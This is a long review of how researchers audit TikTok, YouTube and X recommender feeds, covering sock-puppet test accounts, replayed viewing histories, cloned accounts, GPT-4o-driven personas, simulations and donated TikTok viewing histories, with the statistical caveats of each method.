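When Finnish researchers failed to reproduce the *Wall Street Journal*'s experiment in 2021, nobody could tell whether TikTok had changed or the accounts had behaved differently. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia had the same problem on a larger scale in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). They tried to reproduce earlier work on which actions shape a TikTok feed, chiefly studies by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman (2022) and by Karan Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). They did not repeat the election audit.

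The replication took about nine person-months. The published code for the 2022 study was incomplete, and the link to the code for the 2024 study didn't work. TikTok's web pages had changed, and changed again several times during the replication. Advertisements now made up about a quarter of the feed. Some of the earlier choices also looked like mistakes, such as having accounts watch the videos meant to match their interests for less time than other videos.

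In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues ran 17 scenarios, most of which paired an ordinary account with one that differed in its location or in what it watched, liked or followed. Each account was meant to watch 250 videos in each of four sessions. They found that watching had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas earlier studies had found that following a creator did. The earlier work had also found that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference, but in these tests accounts that watched videos four times received noticeably more of the same kind.

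The results depended heavily on how the team measured similarity. The stricter measure divided the number of hashtags two videos shared by the total number of different hashtags on the two videos. By this measure, feeds in the United States were 25–38% similar to each other, while feeds in most of the other countries tested were about ten times less similar. The looser measure counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, and gave 80–90% within the United States and about 65% across most countries. The first measure could suggest that location changes the feed dramatically, and the second that its influence is fairly modest.

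The finding about likes and follows is also uncertain because TikTok's recommender system may never have received most of these signals. If so, comparing their effect with that of watching reveals little about how much weight TikTok gives a like. After the experiment, the team requested the data that TikTok held on the test accounts. The viewing histories matched the team's own records almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for people who used only the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected.

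The election audit avoided this weakness because its accounts used the phone app and relied on watching alone. However, if watching is the strongest signal, as Mosnar and colleagues found, the 48 engagement models left out the most important one.

Mosnar and colleagues also had trouble with detection. TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to give up. Some of the servers the team had rented to disguise the accounts' locations were not in the advertised countries, which may have aroused suspicion. A ban leaves an obvious gap in the data, but a platform could also let a suspected bot continue while ignoring its actions or showing it a different feed. Investigators might then mistake its records for an ordinary user's. Requesting the platform's data afterwards, as Mosnar's team did, can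 reveal ignored actions but not a feed altered for other reasons.

### Later tests of topics and comments

Newer audits suggest that TikTok responds more strongly to some interests than to others. *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026) found that TikTok began to strongly favour an account's interests, usually within the first 200 videos. The study's 2025 preprint lists four runs from June 2024 in which accounts interested in gaming were shown 53% to 66% gaming videos and about 3% food videos.

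In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested whether contentious topics get the same treatment. The study, also from the Kempelen Institute, used 68 accounts for up to 16 days each and recorded more than 80,000 videos. The topics were US politics, vaccination, climate change and the flat-earth theory, with cooking as a neutral comparison. Each account watched to the end, liked and bookmarked the videos that a language model classified as matching its interests.

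When the team trained accounts on both cooking and a contentious subject, cooking videos soon took over the feed. The team then trained eight accounts on each contentious subject alone, but let them watch cooking videos if any appeared. Over 15 days, these accounts received the following numbers of videos on their original subject.

| Subject of training | Videos on that subject received by eight accounts |
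|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

The accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos received only about two videos on vaccination each. The popularity of cooking doesn't seem to fully explain this, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics were similarly common, yet the accounts received about 40 times as many videos on politics as on vaccination. TikTok may restrict subjects that attract misinformation, though the experiment can't establish that. The results also don't mean that anti-vaccine videos rarely reach real users, who may search for them, follow the people who make them or have no interest in cooking.

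Pecher and colleagues did not find the Republican advantage seen in 2024. Accounts trained on left-leaning videos and accounts trained on right-leaning videos received similar amounts of political content that matched their training. In January 2026, the team trained four more accounts equally on both sides. Judging by the trend line, the left-leaning share of the partisan videos these accounts received rose from about 85% at the start to 90% at the end.

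The two audits don't contradict each other, because they took place more than a year apart, under different presidents, and the later accounts used the website and kept engaging with videos that matched their political leaning. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may have made left-leaning videos more popular. Whatever the reason, the Republican skew of 2024 can't be assumed to be permanent.

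*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) tested whether TikTok orders the comments under the same video differently for left-leaning and right-leaning users. The researchers trained ten accounts for each side in April 2025. In a pilot, passively watching partisan videos had not been enough to give the accounts a recognisable political leaning, so the researchers had them search for well-known partisan channels and watch 50 videos a day for at least three days. Seventeen accounts then passed a check that their recommendations were sufficiently political and leaned the intended way. The pilot result is surprising because passive watching had worked in the election audit, but those accounts had watched up to 400 videos for a minute each in the phone app.

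The 17 trained accounts and five untrained ones opened 65 election videos from politically neutral channels and recorded the comments. All the accounts saw nearly the same top ten comments, but often in a different order. To separate the effect of politics from chance, Yan and Wu used a statistic that runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when accounts on opposite political sides differ more than accounts on the same side. It was close to zero for most videos but exceeded 0.25 for more than a quarter of them.

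It is less clear whether the reordering favours comments that users agree with. Only five of the videos with strong reordering had enough comments from both sides for Yan and Wu to examine this, and all five came from the public-affairs broadcaster C-SPAN. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top. Left-leaning comments showed no consistent pattern, and on one video they appeared in fourth place more often for right-leaning accounts than for left-leaning ones.

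## Test accounts that imitate real people on YouTube and X

Scripted test accounts do things that no real user does, such as watching every video for the same number of seconds. To make the accounts more lifelike, one team had them replay real people's viewing histories on YouTube, and another team, working on X, used a language model to choose each account's reaction to each post. Both designs work well for finding out why a feed changes, but they bring the method only slightly closer to measuring what a population sees.

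### Replaying real viewing histories

When someone watches a lot of far-right videos on YouTube, the recommender system may have led them to those videos, or they may have sought them out. Their watch history can't show which happened, because it doesn't include what they would have watched if they had only followed recommendations. A test account that only clicks on recommendations can't show this either, because there is no real person to compare it with.

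Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined test accounts with records of what real people watched. The records came from the measurement company Nielsen, which had permission from a panel of 87,988 Americans to record the web addresses they visited on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. The team drew sequences of 120 videos from the histories of the 4,583 panel members who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. They scored each video's politics by its channel and grouped the sequences by the kind of news they contained.

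The main experiment used 125 of these sequences, which the team calls focal users: 32 from the centrist group and 93 from the far-right group. For each one, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One account then watched the 60 videos that the real person had watched next. The other three then followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one at random from the home page. To allow for chance differences between feeds, the team ran most sets more than once, which produced 1,304 sequences in all.

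To separate the person's preference from the recommendations, the team used a subtraction:

Preference = partisanship of the videos the real person watched − partisanship of the videos an account reached by following recommendations

On a scale where zero is politically neutral and higher scores are further right, the replaying account might average 0.20 and the account following recommendations 0.08. The method would then attribute the difference of 0.12 to the person's own choices. If the second account averaged 0.25 instead, the difference would be −0.05, and the recommendations would be more partisan than the person.

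On average, the recommendations were less partisan than the people. In a statistical model that allowed for the contents of each history, the gap was 0.047 for the home page, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos. For comparison, the standard deviation of the videos' scores was 0.08. The gap was wider for people who had watched more far-right videos. Watching 30 more of them in the first 60 would add 0.06 to 0.09. The gap did not change over the next 60 videos, so the recommendations showed no sign of leading steadily towards the extremes. Far-left histories gave similar results.

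Another experiment measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Test accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right history, then switched to videos from a centrist history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those of a centrist viewer. The home page changed more slowly and still offered a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. Starting with a far-right history of 120 videos slowed the home page's change further but made no difference to the sidebar.

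In this design, "preference" means any difference between what a person watched and what an account blindly following recommendations would watch. This may include videos the person found through recommendations, by picking the few partisan items from a mostly moderate list, which an account choosing at random would rarely do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that YouTube was not moving passive viewers to the far right, but weaker evidence that recommendations have little effect on what partisans watch. The results also describe YouTube in early 2023, when the accounts replayed months of older viewing in two or three days.

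Using real histories makes it easier to measure a population. Every history came from a panel member, so the team knew how common each type was and could weight the results. Far-right histories made up about three-quarters of the experiment but only about 1% of the histories the team had grouped.

However, the weights cover only fairly heavy desktop viewers, fewer than one in ten of the 48,026 panel members who had watched any YouTube. The panel data also included the videos people opened, but not the recommendations they scrolled past. The experiment therefore recorded what YouTube offered some months later to a test account imitating each person, which may differ from what it had offered the person.

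### Cloning accounts to test TikTok's controls

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a quicker way to give several accounts the same viewing history. The TikTok app reports to the company's servers which videos an account has watched. The team recorded these reports from one account, rewrote them to appear to come from new accounts, and sent them to TikTok. The new accounts, or clones, acquired the history without watching any videos.

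To check the technique, the team made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and retrieved the next 200 videos in each feed. The clones' share of cooking videos did not differ significantly from the original's and was well above that of three accounts with no history.

The team then used clones to test what happens when a user tires of a subject. Accounts that kept watching cooking videos received feeds that were 30.5% cooking. The share was 16% for clones that skipped these videos and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not Interested", which was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history. The button works, but users have to long-press a video or open the "Share" menu to find it. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, it reduced the topic's share more than skipping did in ten and made no significant difference in five.

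Kaplan and colleagues also compared accounts that later began watching the subject again with accounts that continued to show disinterest. Among those that resumed watching, the accounts that had previously skipped the videos received significantly more of them than the comparison accounts in 11 of the 15 runs. For accounts that had used "Not Interested", this happened in only five. The team calls this a relapse, but part of the increase is TikTok's response to accounts that had gone back to watching every video on the subject.

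Since the clones share a history, differences between their later feeds are strong evidence about the controls. But the clones are artificial accounts with a single interest. A real person who loses interest in cooking will probably start watching something else, which would also push cooking out of the feed. Kaplan and colleagues say they don't claim real users would see effects of the same size.

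### Changing one attribute on X

A replayed history contains no reactions to new posts. To simulate such reactions, Morosini and colleagues created 14 personas, or written descriptions of invented Americans, from census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of voters into nine political types. Whenever an account came to a post, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the persona and the post, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

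The team wanted to change what X could tell about a user without changing how the user behaved. They define the effect of such a change as

Δ = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₀, π]

Here *Y* is a feature of the feed, such as the share of political posts, and E is its average over many accounts. *S* is what X can see or infer about the user, such as age. π is the rule that turns posts into reactions, in this case GPT-4o with a particular persona. If *s*₀ is an age of 25 and *s*₁ an age of 55, Δ is the effect of the stated age alone on the feed. Comparing real people of 25 and 55 would also change π, because the two groups click on different things.

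The rule stays fixed, but the actions can change. If X shows the "older" account different posts, the account will like different posts, and its later recommendations will change again. Δ includes these knock-on effects.

The team sensibly changed only the account's visible details, not the persona's text. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that in simulated users, a trait meant to control only how long they browsed also changed what they engaged with. Changing the age in the persona could similarly have changed what the model engaged with.

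Each persona was to have 80 accounts: 20 that matched the persona, 20 with a different location, 20 with a different age and 20 with a different gender. Accounts showed X their location through the IP address, their age through the birth date and their gender through the display name. Of the 1,120 planned accounts, many failed X's verification checks and only 826 ran, or about 15 per group instead of 20. They browsed from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

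### X's algorithmic and chronological feeds

Each account divided its sessions between X's For You feed, which a recommender system orders, and its Following feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Morosini and colleagues calculated how much more common each kind of post was in the For You feed:

Amplification = (share of For You feed ÷ share of Following feed − 1) × 100%

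| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

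These are relative changes. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed and about 18.4% of the For You feed, while toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and about 5.4% of the For You feed.

The Following feed is not a neutral baseline. Before the experiment, GPT-4o chose which accounts to follow from X's page of suggestions, and the test accounts added only 13 follows in total afterwards. Right-leaning posts were more than twice as common as left-leaning ones in the Following feed, although eight of the 14 personas leaned left. X's suggestions and the news of a Republican victory may each have contributed to that imbalance.

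*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a separate audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, also found an advantage for the right. The audit used 120 simpler test accounts on X during the same election, and right-leaning accounts gained most when X recommended posts from accounts a user does not follow. The test accounts followed chosen lists and did not react to posts, so lifelike reactions may not be necessary to detect a tilt of this kind.

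### Averages that hide differences between personas

Changing a test account's age, gender or location had almost no effect on its feed on average. Morosini and colleagues estimated the effect of each attribute on six features of the feed. Only two of the 18 estimates were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests.

An average near zero can hide real effects on individual personas. If a higher age raised the share of political posts by two percentage points for one persona and lowered it by two for another, the average effect would be zero even though age changed both feeds. The team therefore tested whether the effects on individual personas could all be zero, and rejected that hypothesis for all six features. An audit that measured only the average would have missed these effects, and could also miss discrimination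 against one group of users.

It is much harder to say which personas X treated differently. Of 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were statistically significant, but chance alone would produce about 13, so roughly half could be false positives. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory. The personas were also changed in different ways. One went from age 30–49 to over 65, and another went from 30–49 to 18–29. Some of the variation in the estimates may come from these differences rather than from the personas.

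### Whether the accounts act like the people described

Morosini and colleagues do not report comparing their accounts' reactions with those of real X users. They did check that the four groups of accounts were equally active, and each group reacted to between 62.5% and 63.7% of posts. Equal activity matters for comparing the groups fairly, but it doesn't show that the accounts react as real users do.

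In some respects the accounts clearly did not behave like real people. They opened the replies to 57% of posts and liked 5.8%, or about one in 17. For *Auditing the audits*, a study of audit methods, volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded what Twitter showed them. The add-on captured 16.7 million views of posts and 91,129 likes, about one like for every 180 views. The volunteers may not be typical either, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. GPT-4o also judged each post without any memory of the previous ones, so seeing ten posts on the same subject could not make an account less likely to engage with the next.

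Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, write that researchers rarely test whether a model's portrayal of, say, a conservative voter matches how actual conservatives respond. To test this, they had three small language models predict real people's replies to posts on X and comments on a news site. Giving a model up to 29 of the person's earlier replies worked better than giving it a written biography, but the predictions were still not very close. This supports the YouTube team's decision to use histories rather than descriptions.

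Adding detail to a persona doesn't necessarily make its predictions more accurate. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) tested predictions of engagement with companies' posts and of clicks on marketing emails. Simple demographic personas did better than detailed customer profiles in both tasks. On the emails, personas giving only age and gender were 70% accurate, compared with 59% for the detailed profiles.

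Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models imitate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in one model's responses. This seems especially relevant to personas described by their political opinions. If GPT-4o makes the same error on X, these personas will click more consistently with their opinions than real people would, and X will personalise their feeds to more partisan tastes.

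### Which errors cancel

Morosini and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need to imitate people perfectly. The accounts' reactions have to be realistic enough for X to personalise the feed, and every account with a given persona has to react by the same rule. An error that is the same in two groups of accounts then cancels out when one group's results are subtracted from the other's.

Suppose real people with a certain persona would see 20% political posts at a stated age of 25 and 24% at 55. If GPT-4o's bias towards political posts adds ten percentage points to both shares, the accounts will record 30% and 34%. The four-point difference is still right, but both levels are ten points too high. If the error is proportional instead and increases each share by half, the accounts will record 30% and 36%, and the difference will be six points instead of four. X's recommendations respond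 to earlier reactions, so the error may not be constant.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much error cancels in a simpler setting. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the results with real surveys. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. Subtracting one country's result from another's therefore removes about 38% of the total error variance.

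The average error was only modestly lower for a difference between two countries (16.6 percentage points) than for a single country's result (19.9), because the difference includes the errors from both countries that don't cancel. Errors should cancel better in the X study, since both sides of its comparison use the same persona. But reactions on X change which post comes next, whereas survey answers don't change the next question. Zerhoudi's result also means that getting the same audit result with several models would be weak reassurance, because the models may all be wrong in the same way.

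Li and Ji's results are another reason to be cautious about comparisons. Their models predicted individual responses almost as well as standard statistical methods, but their errors were about twice as large when estimating the effect of an intervention. Effect estimates were only slightly more accurate in countries where the simulated responses looked more realistic (a correlation of 0.10). Showing that test accounts like and skip posts at human rates would therefore be useful but would not establish that they measure the effect of age or gender correctly.

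The comparison of X's two feeds is more exposed to bias from GPT-4o's tendencies than the comparison of ages or genders. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that these tendencies may have shaped the For You feed and so affected the size of the amplification.

### How session length and followed accounts affect an audit

Investigators also have to decide how many accounts a test account should follow and how far it should scroll. *Auditing the audits* tested these choices on a simulated version of Twitter. The simulation used 6,363 real accounts from a database of French political tweets. Machine-learning models trained on the volunteers' records estimated how likely each account was to like or retweet posts from the people it followed. Each account got one feed ranked by these estimates and another in chronological order.

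Test accounts that followed too few others made the ranked and chronological feeds look more alike than they were. With 10 to 100 followed accounts, the median post was 4.8 hours old in the ranked feed and 2.8 hours old in the chronological one. With realistic numbers, the medians were 4.5 hours and 47 minutes, so the gap grew from two hours to almost four. An earlier audit of Twitter had used test accounts that followed fewer than 60 others, although three-quarters of users followed more than 150.

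For author variety, scrolling too little had the opposite effect and overstated the difference between the feeds. In the top ten posts alone, authors were 40% less varied in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The difference was 30% when session lengths matched the volunteers'.

The volunteers' median session was 30 posts. The accounts on X logged about 25 posts a day over up to eight sessions, so they saw little more than the top of each feed. The simulation measured authors and the age of posts rather than toxicity, but it suggests longer sessions might have produced a smaller difference between X's feeds.

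*Auditing the audits* also shows how a population average can mislead. The ranked feed mostly gave simulated users more posts from their own political side, although far-left users also received more posts from far-right politicians who shared their hostility to elites. Averaged across all users, posts by far-right members of parliament appeared 70% more often in the ranked feed, which looks like a bias towards the right. On X, the left-leaning test accounts received more right-leaning posts too, so a preference for each user's own side can't fully explain that result. The simulation left out posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, which X's For You feed includes.

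### Fourteen personas and a population

Even perfectly realistic personas represent X's users only if they appear in the right proportions. Morosini and colleagues drew theirs at random from real population figures, but 14 personas are too few to match a country's population. Four of the 14 belong to what Pew calls the "Outsider Left", a young, liberal group that makes up 10% of the American public, and none of the 14 is over 65.

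Toxic posts were 80% more common in the For You feed for left-leaning accounts, with no significant change for right-leaning ones, so the overall figure of 39% depends on how many personas of each kind the team drew. Weighting could reduce the influence of the Outsider Left, but it could not account for "Stressed Sideliners", the 15% of American adults whom Pew describes as largely disconnected from politics, because none of the accounts imitated them.

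## TikTok viewing histories given by users

TikTok keeps a viewing history for every user and will give users a copy of their own, which they can donate to researchers. Unlike data from test accounts, these histories record what real users viewed. A few hundred donors can supply millions of views, but donors are the small minority of users who are willing to take part and manage to complete the donation.

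### From a legal request to a dataset

Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives people the right to see the personal data that companies hold on them. Most platforms comply by offering a button or form that produces a downloadable file, as *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* explains. TikTok also provides this file to users in the United States.

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) describes how users can give researchers their viewing histories. The donor requests a file of their data in the app's settings, waits a few days for TikTok to prepare it, downloads it and opens it on the researchers' website. Before anything leaves the donor's device, the site's software removes private messages, profile details, IP addresses and purchases. The donor must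 include the viewing history but can hold back other parts, such as searches and comments, before uploading the rest. The team paid $5 for the viewing history, $1 for most of the optional parts and $4 for a survey.

For each view, the history contains only the video's web address and the time the person started watching, so the researchers had to look up every address to identify the video. They obtained details for 83.4% of the 4.9 million different videos in their files. Users or TikTok had deleted the rest, or the accounts that posted them had become private.

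The file doesn't include how long the person watched each video, so researchers estimate this from the gap between the start of one video and the next. If one video starts at 20:00:00 and the next at 20:00:12, the person probably watched the first for 12 seconds. If the next starts an hour later, the person probably took a break. Zannettou's team used a statistical model to separate viewing from breaks and set the cutoff at 105 seconds. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, applied the same kind of model to other users' histories and got 181 seconds. Neither team could tell how long people watched the last video before a break.

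### What 347 donors watched

Zannettou's team recruited donors in early 2022 through a Twitter post and Facebook advertisements aimed at American adults. The 347 donors supplied records of 9.2 million video views from July 2020 to February 2022. The median donor watched about 90 videos a day, for a total of 27 minutes, and donors watched 45% of videos to the end.

Only 10.3% of views were of videos from accounts the donor already followed, so estimating exposure from followed accounts would have missed about nine-tenths of what these people saw.

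Donors also watched more videos over time, rising from an average of 107 a day at the start of their histories to more than 200 after 80 days of use, while the share they watched to the end stayed about the same. The makeup of the sample weakens this as evidence that TikTok draws people in. The team accepted only histories covering at least three months, and all the donors were still using the app, so the data excluded anyone who had tried TikTok, lost interest and left.

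The advertisements targeted the United States, but 52% of those who answered the survey lived in Africa, where the researchers suspect the payments were more attractive. Some people tried to get paid more than once. The team caught 31 duplicate or near-duplicate files sent under different email addresses, for which it would have paid $571.

### How much of a feed is personalised

Researchers can also use donated histories to estimate how much of a feed reflects a person's past behaviour. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the first 1,000 videos from each of 220 of Zannettou's donors. They labelled a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag or creator with one of the previous 50 videos that the person had liked or watched to the end.

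Some videos will meet the conditions for personalisation by chance, because hashtags such as #funny are so common. To measure how many, Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled the histories, so that each person's tenth video, for instance, came from the tenth position in a random donor's history. In these shuffled histories, 20% of the videos still counted as personalised. The figure was 31% for five test accounts with fixed behaviour, such as skipping every video or liking half of them at random, and a little over 50% for the real histories. The researchers concluded that TikTok was using people's interests to choose 30% to 50% of their videos.

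The lower end of that range subtracts the full 20% from the real figure, and the upper end subtracts nothing. A simple correction gives a figure in between. If a share *p* of videos is personalised and the conditions wrongly label a fifth of the others, then

*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5

and *p* is about 38%.

Hashtags only roughly indicate what a video is about. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, give the example of two videos tagged #reddye, one about dyeing hair and the other about food colouring. They used an AI model that analyses pictures and sound to compare the videos themselves, across donated histories containing 2.65 million videos. Feeds became more individual over time and did not converge on whatever was trending.

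Vombatkere and colleagues also compared the 40 donors with the most personalised feeds to the 40 with the least personalised. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. Videos from followed accounts made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. The team concluded that likes and follows drive personalisation more than watching does. But its method counted a video as personalised if it resembled one the person had liked, so people who like more videos would score higher even if TikTok did not use likes. The later tests by Mosnar and colleagues suggested that watching matters more, but they were missing likes and follows, so the question remains open.

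### The Washington Post's readers

The *Washington Post* asked readers to send in their TikTok viewing histories. According to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025), more than 1,100 volunteers shared six months of history, and the newspaper collected details of 14.8 million videos. The project's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’*, calls this the largest database of TikTok user data ever assembled. The published analyses used data from 800 to 900 of the volunteers.

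The first analysis appeared just before the 2024 presidential election. Women received about 11% more content about Kamala Harris than men did, and 40% more videos from her campaign, according to a summary reposted in Tech Nuggets with Technology's *An analysis of 800 US adults' TikTok feeds* (2024). Men received more content about Donald Trump. Damon McCoy, a professor at NYU, said that one of the "big questions" was how much of the gap came from the algorithms and how much from what people wanted to watch. Viewing histories can't separate these causes, because TikTok may be responding to a user's gender, the videos they have watched, or both. Test accounts that differed only in stated gender could isolate the effect of gender.

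A later analysis by the *Post* compared how hard it is to get different subjects out of a feed. For each video on a subject, the *Post* counted the videos on the same subject among the previous 50 and the next 50. It then averaged the change separately for videos that people had watched almost to the end and videos they had skipped. For example, if watching one video was followed by 0.22 more of the same kind, and skipping one by 0.10 fewer, it would take 2.2 skips to undo one viewing. The *Post*'s figure was 2.2 skips for mental health and 1.3 for cats or politics, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025), which republished the article. A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it did not "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works".

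The *Post* found a real pattern in people's feeds, but it is less certain that TikTok's software treats mental health differently from other topics, because people also choose which videos to watch. Someone who watches a video about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to the end may be wondering whether they have it, and may be searching for more videos about it that evening. The viewing history doesn't record how someone reached each video or whether they pressed "Not Interested". Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the *Post* on a parallel project, suggested that people may want to engage with mental health only sometimes. Cloned test accounts would allow a cleaner comparison between topics.

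The *Post* also looked at time spent on the app. In *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, Gallagher (2025) reports that light users' daily viewing rose from 32 minutes to 71 after five months, while heavy users stayed at about four hours. If the newspaper grouped people by how much they watched at the start, part of the rise may have occurred because some people watched unusually little in their first week and then returned to normal.

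### Who agrees and who finishes

Most people who could donate their data don't. Yang and colleagues invited 1,590 TikTok users who had just completed a survey about addiction to the app. Of these, 430 signed up and 187 submitted a file. The team rejected 48 files that covered fewer than 90 days of use and 32 in the wrong format, which left 107 donors, or 6.7% of those invited.

*Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports similar results from a larger German project. In 2024, 49 of the 845 TikTok users in its survey panel (5.8%) donated a usable history. The rates for YouTube (7.7%) and Instagram (8.2%) were higher. Six months later the TikTok rate was 7.2%, but only eight of the original 49 donated their TikTok data again.

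More people say they would donate their data than actually do. In one survey of German Facebook users, about 80% said they were willing, but only a third of those succeeded, according to *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026). In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) followed 769 members of an online panel who used Facebook and had a Google account. Of these, 62% consented and 21% donated, a high rate that may reflect how active they already were in the panel. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that requests for Facebook and Instagram data covering longer periods lost more participants, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver the files.

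Low participation matters more when donors differ from non-donors. *Assessing mobile instant messenger networks with donated data*, a study of WhatsApp users, found no difference in donation rates by gender, but people with more education were more likely to donate. *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* cites one study in which heavier social media users, left-leaning people and people interested in politics were more likely to donate, and another in which Facebook donors and non-donors reported using the site equally often. According to the same paper, few researchers have tested whether donors differ in what the donated data is meant to measure.

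Yang's survey allows a rough test of this kind because everyone answered the addiction questions before the team asked for data. The researchers classed 27% of those surveyed as "highly likely addicted" to TikTok, compared with 36% of the donors (39 of 107). Some of the difference may be chance, and some may come from the 90-day rule, which excluded people who rarely open the app.

### How accurate and complete the files are

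The viewing histories seem to be accurate. Yang and colleagues used TikTok, requested their own files and found nothing missing in spot checks. Mosnar's team found that TikTok's histories for its test accounts almost exactly matched the team's own records. The files also include videos that people barely saw. In the data that Vombatkere's team used, people had swiped past roughly one video in ten within a second, so the history is closer to a record of exposure than of attention.

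Other parts are less reliable. In Zannettou's data, likes were missing for the same two months in every file, and comments came without the videos they belonged to. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, collected TikTok files from 466 participants, but only 119 of the files contained any viewing history. The researchers suggest that the other participants may have used TikTok very little or only recently, chosen privacy settings that limit what it keeps, or run into a technical fault. If light use is the main reason, the usable files over-represent heavy users even among people who completed every step.

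Donors can also delete entries before they upload a file. In the German project, 13% of donors in the first round did so, often removing a large share of their entries. They mostly deleted searches, comments and the names of people they followed. No one deleted any of their TikTok viewing history, perhaps because a list of links reveals little at first glance. In *Meaningful informed consent?* (Groot Kormelink, Houwing and colleagues, 2025), 20 people were asked to think aloud while donating, and some overlooked the delete function.

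How far back a history goes depends on the platform. Some of the views in Zannettou's files were 19 months old. Yang and colleagues report a limit of 180 days, and the German researchers report that TikTok typically provides three months and Instagram only seven days. Platforms can also change the format without warning. Facebook did so during the German project's second round, and the researchers' software could not read an unknown number of files.

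Missing videos are a more serious problem for anyone studying harm. Yang's team could retrieve details for 88% of its videos, slightly more than Zannettou's, but the missing ones are unlikely to be typical because TikTok removes videos that break its rules. If a sixth of the videos were missing, and 5% of those were harmful compared with 1% of the rest, the true share would be about 1.7%, but researchers would measure 1%. Looking up the videos' addresses soon after each donation or recording people's screens as they watch would help, but neither can recover a video that disappeared before the study began.

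All the American histories described here predate TikTok's change of US ownership. Masood and colleagues note that they finished collecting data before a US entity acquired the service and before its new terms took effect on 22 January 2026.

### What weighting can correct

If researchers know how donors differ from the population, they can adjust for the differences. Suppose heavy users make up 60% of donors but only 20% of the population, and a larger share of what they see is harmful. Without adjustment, the average across donors would overstate the share of harmful content that the average person sees.

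| Group | Share of donors | Share of population | Weight per donor | Harmful share of each person's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 60% | 20% | 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 40% | 80% | 80 ÷ 40 = 2 | 1% |

The raw average across donors is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%. Weighting each group by its real share of the population gives 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%, so the raw figure was almost double what it should have been.

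Both figures are averages of people's individual shares rather than prevalence. If each heavy user watches four times as many videos as other people do, weighted prevalence is

(0.2 × 4 × 5% + 0.8 × 1 × 1%) ÷ (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 3%

These corrections work only if the heavy users who donate see the same things as the heavy users who don't. Suppose people who worry about their feeds are more willing to take part, and harmful videos make up only 2% of views among all heavy users. The true average is then 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.2%. If instead people with the worst feeds are too embarrassed to share them, and the figure for all heavy users is 9%, the true average is 2.6%. The donated files would be identical in both cases, so the weighted estimate would be 1.8% each time.

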